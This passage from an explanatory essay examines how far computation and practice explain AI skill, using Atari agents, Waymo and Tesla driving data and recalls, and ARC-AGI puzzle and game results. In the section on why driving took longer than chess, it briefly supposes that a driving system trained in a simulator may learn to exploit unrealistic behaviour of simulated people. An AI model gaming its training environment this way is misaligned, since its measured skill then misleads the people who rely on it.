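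NVIDIA's NitroGen (2025) learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. After further training on a game it had not seen, it had a success rate up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than the same kind of network without the earlier training. If that network succeeded in 20% of attempts, NitroGen would succeed in about 30%. Some skill did carry over, but 52% was the largest gain, and NitroGen still needed training on the new game.

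Broad training has not yet replaced practice at a particular game either. In 14 of the 16 Atari games in *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained for a single game ranked ahead of general models that process images and text.

### Practice, childhood and evolution

Chollet explains these results by saying that the developers used large amounts of practice to produce skill. An agent with 42 years of experience playing Atari games may play better than a person with two hours, but it is much less intelligent by his measure, which is how efficiently a system acquires skill.

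One reply is that people have had plenty of training too. A 20-year-old has spent roughly 117,000 hours awake, largely seeing, moving and handling objects. Before that, evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Dubey and colleagues' experiment supports this reply, since people lost much of their speed when a game no longer looked like the world they knew. Chollet's formula also includes what a learner already knows, so a fair comparison would have to count what people learned in childhood.

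Even so, hours of experience don't account for the whole difference. At 926 hours per game, DQN would need about 51,000 hours to learn the 55 Atari games in Schwarzer and colleagues' set, less than half of the 20-year-old's waking life. But it would then need another 926 hours for the next game, because its practice doesn't carry over. The 20-year-old would need about two, because what people learn in childhood helps with every new game. Evolution can't have prepared people for Atari games in particular, so whatever it contributed must be much more general.

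The reply is therefore right that people aren't beginners, but it doesn't refute Chollet's main point, because people differ from these agents in how much of their past experience they can reuse. The two-hour agents narrowed the gap within single games by processing each experience more thoroughly. Agents like SIMA and NitroGen, whose developers changed the range of experience as well as the amount of computation, provide better evidence about carrying skill over to new games.

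## Autonomous driving: computation, data and rare situations

Driving is a single task, but it is a harder test than a video game of whether skill carries over to new situations. Traffic never repeats itself exactly, and a driver cannot restart after a serious mistake. Companies have worked on automating driving for more than 15 years, so there is a long record of what faster computers and more practice contributed.

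### From sensors to a planned path

A driving system repeats the same steps several times a second.

1. Sensors record the surroundings. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras.
2. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, each with a position, size, direction and speed.
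3. Prediction software estimates where each object could go in the next few seconds.
4. Planning software compares possible paths for the car and chooses one.
5. Control software turns the path into steering and braking.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and a cyclist 35 metres ahead is travelling at 5, so the car will catch up in five seconds. A parked van blocks the cyclist's way. The car's software might predict an 80% chance that the cyclist swings out around the van and a 20% chance that the cyclist stops. If overtaking then carries a 1% risk of a collision, and the planner treats a collision as equivalent to a delay of 100,000 seconds, that risk counts as an expected delay of 1,000 seconds, whereas slowing down delays the car by only a few seconds.

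Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a Waymo model for prediction and planning that works much like a language model. It receives five seconds of movements by nearby road users, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then generates the next 11 seconds in small steps. If S is the scene and A₁, A₂ and so on are the movements of eight road users at each step, the probability of a whole future is

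p(A₁, A₂, …, A_T | S) = p(A₁ | S) × p(A₂ | A₁, S) × … × p(A_T | A₁, …, A_(T−1), S)

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so if the cyclist swings out in one step, the cars behind can brake in the next. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to what road users did in recordings.

A modular system is built from separate stages. Engineers can test each stage and find out which one failed, but each stage passes on only a summary. If the perception software lists a police officer only as a pedestrian, the planner cannot respond to a raised hand. In an end-to-end system, developers train one network to turn sensor data into a path, so no fixed summary discards details. Tesla moved its software in this direction in 2024. With an end-to-end system, however, engineers find it harder to work out why the car chose a path, or to correct one mistake without changing other behaviour.

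### Computing power in the car

At 67 miles per hour, a car covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so its onboard computer has to be fast as well as energy-efficient. Nvidia, which supplies many carmakers, rated its 2016 car computer at 24 trillion simple operations per second. Its computers in current cars include Orin, at 254 trillion, and Thor, at about 1,000 trillion. From the 2016 computer to Thor, the rating rose fortyfold in nine years. Tesla designs its own computers, and the one it introduced in 2019 performs 144 trillion operations per second.

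Moravec estimated the whole human brain's processing power at 100 trillion instructions per second. Chipmakers count simpler operations than his instructions, but if we take their figures at face value, Teslas have had a brain's worth of processing power since 2019. They still needed a human supervisor. In 2016 Tesla announced that its new cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In January 2025 its head, Elon Musk, conceded that the company would have to upgrade even the 2019 computer for customers who had bought the self-driving software.

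Tesla said in advance how much computing power would be enough, which defenders of the sufficiency claim rarely do, but its estimate was too low for the software it could write. Better software might eventually make the older computer sufficient, just as a modern chess program plays at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC.

### Why driving took longer than chess

Driving has proved harder to automate than chess, even though most adults can learn to drive and hardly any can become a chess grandmaster. In the 1980s, Moravec noted that computers did well at checkers and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. His explanation for this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, was that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because they are unaware of how much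 processing it takes.

Perception is only part of what makes driving harder to automate than chess. The rules of chess define every legal move, but nobody can list everything that may happen on a road. A chess program can also play millions of games against itself, because the rules determine exactly what each move does. A driving simulator has to imitate other people, and a system trained in it may learn to exploit unrealistic behaviour in the simulated people.

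Errors also matter more. Human drivers in four American cities have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to a study discussed below. A system that made one crash-causing mistake every 10,000 miles would look excellent on an ordinary trip but crash 25 times as often as people.

Forecasts in the 2010s mostly extrapolated from how well the cars drove on ordinary trips. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee on board who could intervene.

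The forecasters were right that driverless cars were possible but wrong about when they would arrive. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

### Scaling laws for driving models

Baniodeh and colleagues, who work at Waymo, tested how much their prediction model gains from more computation. Their data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven compute budgets that spanned a little over two orders of magnitude. The best prediction error for each budget fitted the formula

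L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where C is training compute, b is negative, and L∞ is a level below which the error never falls. To see what the constant does, imagine a system with 100 failures, of which 40 are out of reach, and suppose that ten times the compute halves the rest. Successive tenfold increases would reduce the total to 70, 55 and 47.5.

A formula without the constant fitted clearly worse. Some of the remaining error may be real unpredictability, since no model can predict where a cyclist will turn if the cyclist has not yet decided. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect their own set-up more, including the limited data, the overlap between training examples and the basic summary of the scene that the model receives.

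They also found that the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. A developer who had already used all 447,000 hours would therefore need about 3.4 million hours of driving to make the best use of a hundred times the compute. At equal compute, the best driving model was about a fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more examples. One possible reason is that most driving is uneventful, such as going straight ahead.

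Lower prediction error does not guarantee better driving, and several earlier studies had found little connection between the two. A model may predict recorded traffic well but fail when its own small mistakes lead to situations that human drivers avoid. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore gave each model a route and let it drive in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible futures, and a selection rule chose a typical one, with a preference for progress. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

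Failures fell as training compute rose, following a curve of the same form as the one for prediction error. Earlier studies had compared models of different designs, which may have hidden the effect of scale. The drop in failures is good evidence that more training made these models drive more like people in simulation. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a cautious car that fell behind the human driver counted as a failure. The range of compute was also too narrow to establish a law for driving quality.

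Extra computation during driving helped too. Small models could compete with larger ones by generating more possible futures, up to 1,024, but the gains diminished, and eventually a larger model could achieve the same performance with less computation.

Other researchers have found similar curves. In *GAIA-1* (2023), a team at the British company Wayve used training runs with less than a twentieth of the compute to predict the final performance of a model that generates driving scenes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied the amount of data instead and found that models that imitate recorded drivers improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes.

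### The arithmetic of rare events

Averages such as prediction error depend mostly on common situations, while the remaining crashes often come from rare ones. If a situation occurs once in a million miles, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million miles. The 5.6 million miles in Waymo's study would contain five or six examples. Waymo's fleet added 50 million driverless miles between March and June 2026, so at that rate it would take six months to collect 100. If the situation were ten times rarer, it would take five years.

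Each further reduction in failures also tends to take more driving data than the last. Suppose a system fails in each kind of situation until it has 100 examples of it, and that three groups of situations cause equal numbers of failures. The first group is a single situation that occurs once every 100,000 miles. The second is ten situations that each occur once every million miles, and the third is a hundred situations that each occur once every ten million miles.

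| Miles driven | Situations the system has learned | Failures per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 million | 1 | 2 |
| 100 million | 11 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 111 | 0 |

The first reduction takes 10 million miles, the second another 90 million, and the third another 900 million. Real roads would have further groups after the third. A faster computer does not make rare events happen more often.

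Developers can make up for the scarcity of rare events by staging them, simulating them, or giving them extra weight in training. Baniodeh and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues in which a larger share of unusual scenes improved performance considerably. These methods work best for situations that somebody has already thought of. A system also needs fewer examples of each situation if it can learn from related ones, as people do. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), an average person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime. More than four in ten drivers would therefore never meet a situation that occurs once in a million miles, and most of the others would have to deal with it without practice.

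### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator, with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

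| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | 95% confidence interval | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to the approximate number of crashes behind each rate (183, 80 and 3). They allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo had three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58, and that difference is too large to be luck.

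The benchmark is easier to question. Infobae reports the objection that average human traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which new human-driven cars also have. Hubbard notes that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so nobody inside the car can be injured. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, however, because crashes with airbag deployments show the same 82% reduction as crashes with injuries.

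The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides an outside check. Companies report even minor contacts, so its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to decide which crashes would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, only 22% of the 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

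In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, while the IIHS study found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two comparisons measured different outcomes over different years, but the benchmark probably matters too, because Waymo's adjustment for busy districts raises the number of crashes expected from human drivers. In Austin, the IIHS study found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, though from a small sample. Waymo's overall advantage looks real, but its size depends heavily on which human drivers its cars are compared with.

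The advantage has also not clearly grown with experience. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo analysed the first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, and found 85% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. After 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. The service expanded into new areas and the benchmark changed, so the driving may still have improved.

There is still too little evidence to show whether self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, since a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing so. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not driven enough to report fatal crashes separately.

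### Recalls and the power cut

Many of Waymo's failures happen in situations that would not confuse most people. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had installed it. The correction clearly did not solve the problem, but the count alone doesn't prove that it had no effect, because more cars were on the road by then and more people were looking out for such incidents.

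After an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 because cars had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, in Phoenix and San Francisco. On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported recalls of all 4,488 vehicles, one again over closed freeway lanes and the other because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

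These problems resemble KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. In both cases, a system performs better than people on average but has a weakness that people easily avoid, and part of that weakness may remain after developers correct the known examples. A recall of this kind usually means a software update for the whole fleet, so a correction that works reaches thousands of cars at once, while driving schools cannot retrain thousands of human drivers at once.

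The whole fleet also shares the same weaknesses. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff. According to the company, so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service. A crash rate per mile does not measure this kind of failure, in which hundreds of cars need human help at once.

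### Tesla's service and remote driving

Remote staff at most driverless services advise the software but don't steer the car, though Tesla's sometimes do. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while a remote operator was driving, one into a metal fence and one into a construction barricade. How much a service relies on remote staff is important for judging what its computers can do, but companies publish little about it.

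Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles from July to November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, even with safety monitors aboard. Her rate for human drivers is based on police-reported crashes, with a rough correction for unreported ones, while Tesla must report even minor contacts. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to be reported to the police, as in the IIHS sample, there would be two in 500,000 miles, about the human rate. The true share may be higher, because regulators have since dropped some trivial incidents from the reporting rules. Nine crashes are too few to show whether Tesla's cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

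In autumn 2026 Tesla started a service with the Cybercab, a car designed to operate without a driver. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts the number of crashes in its first two months at eight. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened during driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a human driver aboard. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven.

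Tesla can collect data from millions of customers' cars, many more than Waymo has, yet it started driverless service years later and on a much smaller scale. The companies differ in sensors, maps and strategy, so the comparison does not isolate one cause, but it makes it hard to believe that either processing power or the quantity of recorded driving determines the result.

### Twenty hours of practice

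The AI researcher Yann LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems still fall short after training on vastly more data. He concludes that current methods lack something important about how people learn. Waymo's 447,000 hours are about 22,000 times his figure for a teenager.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in several ways. The teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. The two also reach different standards of safety, since new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver. Every car in a fleet can also use the same training. Divided among Waymo's 4,488 vehicles, 447,000 hours is about 100 hours each, close to what a careful learner might get. This average measures training time per driver, not how efficiently the system learns, so it counts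 against an economic objection but not against LeCun's.

His point is strongest for rare situations. Waymo had to recall its software over flooded roads, police officers directing traffic and school buses. Few learners practise with the first two during their 20 hours, but they cope because they know what deep water does to cars and what a raised hand means. An instructor can explain the rule about school buses in one sentence.

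### What the driver still lacks

Today's self-driving services needed faster computers because they have to turn lidar and camera data into a plan within a fraction of a second. Baniodeh and colleagues' models also improved with more training compute. But the extra computing power helped only when combined with recorded driving, good sensors, and years of finding and correcting particular failures. This is evidence that computing power is one input among several and is not sufficient by itself, at least at the levels that Moravec and Tesla named.

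Waymo's record is strong evidence that ordinary city driving does not require general intelligence, despite the failed forecasts. Its system can only drive, yet it has covered hundreds of millions of miles with fewer injuries than people would probably have caused. However, it operates only in chosen cities, and it can still refer situations that its software can't interpret with confidence to a person.

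## General-purpose models on puzzles and games they have not seen

Waymo's software can only drive, and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Developers of large language models instead train one network, first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and then on conversation, mathematics, programming and much else. When such a model does well at a game its developers never had in mind, the skill must come from something it learned for another purpose. If the game really is new to the model, its success can show adaptation, whereas AlphaZero's wins show what a training method achieves after millions of games.

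The best-known tests of this ability are the three versions of ARC-AGI. Chollet published the first in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now runs all three.

### A puzzle with two examples

In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the invented puzzle below, each digit stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell.

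```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
0 2 0 0     0 2 0 0     0 0 1 0     0 0 1 0     2 0 0 1
0 0 0 0  →  0 2 0 0     0 0 0 0  →  0 0 1 0     0 0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0 0     0 2 0 0     0 0 5 0     0 0 5 0     5 0 0 0
0 0 0 0     0 2 0 0     0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
```

Both examples fit the rule that a coloured cell extends downwards until it meets a 5 or the edge. The first example alone would also fit a rule that the cell fills its column, but in the second the line stops above the 5. Under the first rule, the left column of the answer is 2, 2, 5, 0 and the right column is 1, 1, 1, 1.

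The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. If a program has 100 operations to choose from, there are a million possible sequences of three and a trillion of six, so a faster computer can handle only slightly longer rules. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combine more rules. People need about 300 seconds for one of these, compared with 30 for a puzzle from the first version.

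Larger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, trained with far more compute, scored about 5% in 2024. Scores rose with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and can use more inference compute on harder questions. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, a gain of roughly five points for each tenfold increase.

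### From 3% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2

In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. The systems in between differed widely in cost.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (2026) | 13.3% | $0.000035 | Public |
| NVARC (2025 contest winner) | 24% | $0.20 | Private |
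| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 37.6% | $2.20 | Withheld from the public |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025) | 54% | $30 | Withheld from the public |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 75% | Under $8 | Public |

AlexNot contains no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe it as a search for short programs that explain the examples. NVARC used a small language model with four billion parameters and trained it further on each puzzle's examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives NVARC's cost. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the first Poetiq system come from ARC Prize.

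Poetiq, a start-up, built software that makes an existing model check its own work. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the model writes a program for each puzzle, and the software runs it, checks it and corrects errors. In the invented puzzle, a program that filled the whole column would fail on the second example, and the model would try again. The software can check a program because the examples include their answers, but many problems outside puzzles offer no such check.

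Spending more raised scores in most of these cases, but the result reported in the last row is better than the one above it, at about a quarter of the price. Part of that difference may come from the choice of puzzles, since Poetiq reported its 75% on the public set.

The 2026 contest gives better evidence of improved methods because entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware. The winning score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the winning team, says that its system relied on open-source AI. The hardware limit therefore did not cover all the computation behind the result, since other developers may have used a great deal of it to train the models the team used.

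### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine mechanics introduced earlier. In one maze-like game, for example, the player faces guards and moving patrols.

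The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic assumptions about objects, shapes, simple physics and beings with goals. Dubey and colleagues found that similar assumptions are very important when people play video games, so these games suit human players even though they require no schooling.

The score for each level compares the number of actions taken by the AI with a human baseline:

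score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI earns 25% for that level; if it needs 100, it earns 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that a score below 1% therefore doesn't mean a model completed fewer than 1% of the levels. At launch, the baseline was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra uses the median action count of the people who completed each level, which is easier to beat.

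The score counts only actions, so a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing points. Like Chollet's definition, the test therefore measures how much experience a system needs and leaves out computation.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
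| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's score, and OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. ARC Prize's table does not list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but its scores for the other two models match those Faisal reports for them with memory features.

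Good results on the grid puzzles do not guarantee good results on the games. On ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the version 2 puzzles but 2.55% on the version 3 games, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. The test software may account for some of this gap, but the gap fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning that abilities that go together in humans need not go together in AI.

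### What the two harness scores measure

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses the foundation now uses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the record gets long, condenses older material (compaction).

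OpenAI's models have several reasoning-effort settings, which roughly control how much they reason before acting. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Cost of the run | Adapter score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
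| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Memory made a much larger difference than reasoning effort. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with the adapter and no extra reasoning beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. On the games both versions solved, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Arranging the same model's memory better therefore increased its skill while reducing its computation.

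But the adapter did not supply a strategy for the games. An experiment with Duke University shows that a harness can. According to The Decoder, a hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, while the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the ability in that case came from the people who wrote the harness. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he accepts general settings available to every customer and rejects software made for the benchmark.

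The adapter score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do, since human players could also remember their earlier thoughts. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. News reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% were comparing an adapter score with a Standard score. On the Standard score, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

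These results were expensive to obtain. The foundation built 135 games and published 25 as demonstrations. If it divided the rest equally between the semi-private set used here and a fully private one, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. Human participants received about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed.

### What produced the rise

Longer reasoning helped on ARC-AGI-1, where o3's score rose with its computation, and on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. On ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, it made almost no difference because scores were already near the maximum. With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move also usually made the whole run cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer moves.

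Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. The foundation believes that developers' models had learned from large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours. The model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, then train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. This can help even if none of the puzzles exactly matches one in the test.

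Practice on similar games may also have helped Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before the model came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older model on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if practice had helped, though Ning's test can't show what data Anthropic used.

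Larger models may have contributed too, but the companies publish too little about model size and training compute for outsiders to measure how much. A small model can also score well. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, although the puzzles were different.

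ARC Prize attributes the scores of Opus 5 and Astra mostly to better reasoning. Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and invented its own notation for objects, positions and plans. When ARC Prize gave Astra a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze game, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. This behaviour is hard to explain as remembering the answers, but it could still be a habit that Astra acquired from training on many similar games.

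### How Chollet's view has changed

Chollet designed ARC-AGI partly as a challenge to deep learning, the approach behind today's large networks, because he thought it produced skill by memorising. He now accepts that reasoning models do more than memorise. *ARC-AGI-3*, which names him as the benchmark's designer, says they have "non-zero fluid intelligence", while language models without this kind of reasoning still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

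The same paper also argues that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. This contrast seems too sharp, because people also slowed down greatly in Dubey and colleagues' altered video game, where their usual knowledge no longer applied.

In September, in a report that Chollet helped review, ARC Prize said that one of its predictions had been wrong. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when the systems solved a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it does not call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any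 human skill as efficiently as a human can.

The foundation openly designs each version of ARC-AGI to expose whatever gap remains, which a critic could call moving the target. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months with the adapter. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas. Designing tests this way is reasonable for guiding research, but it makes the next failure weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because the designers will have looked for tasks on which current models fail.

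### Chess and Pokémon

General models have done worse at chess than their other abilities would suggest. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, held a chess tournament for eight of them. They played without a chess engine, and a model lost the game if it failed four times to make a legal move. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against o3 within a few moves because it kept proposing illegal ones. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200.

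This is an ordinary amateur's level, and the model ran in a data centre, whereas Stockfish 8 could match Kasparov on a 1994 PC. We can learn little about today's models from this comparison because they are much newer than o3, but it shows that a general system can use a lot of computation without playing well.

General models have done better at long role-playing games, with help. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on a live stream. An independent engineer had written a harness that read information from the game's memory, kept a map of places the model had visited, and let it call on specialised copies of itself for tasks such as boulder puzzles. Google later reported that the run took 813 hours of play, and that a second run with an improved harness took about half as long. The model mistakenly looked for a cup of tea, an item that gets the player past some guards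 in a later remake but does not exist in the original.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished one of those remakes, Pokémon FireRed. Many walkthroughs of these games are available online, so finishing a game mainly tests planning and memory over a long period. A good score on ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence that a model can discover unknown rules.

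### What remains of the older argument

Sceptics have long argued that mastering games brings machines no closer to general intelligence. They were right about Deep Blue and AlphaZero, whose skill was limited to the games they were built or trained for. General models learned from text, code and many kinds of exercise, and as a result became able to play unfamiliar games. This refutes the stronger claim that machines can play well only when people have supplied the strategy or the machine has practised that very game. It does not directly refute the sceptics' original argument, because these models did not become general by mastering games.

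A sceptic can still question how unfamiliar the games are. Chollet's formula divides by both what a system already knows and its new experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions taken during the test. A model that had practised on a million similar games could therefore match Astra's score while being far less intelligent by Chollet's definition. Outsiders cannot tell how unfamiliar the games are to a model without knowing its training data.

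The other doubt is whether the ability extends beyond games. ARC Prize acknowledges that its environments are small and deterministic, and that each has a fixed goal. Real work often lacks all three features. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities and had scored 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

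## How much of general ability comes from computing power

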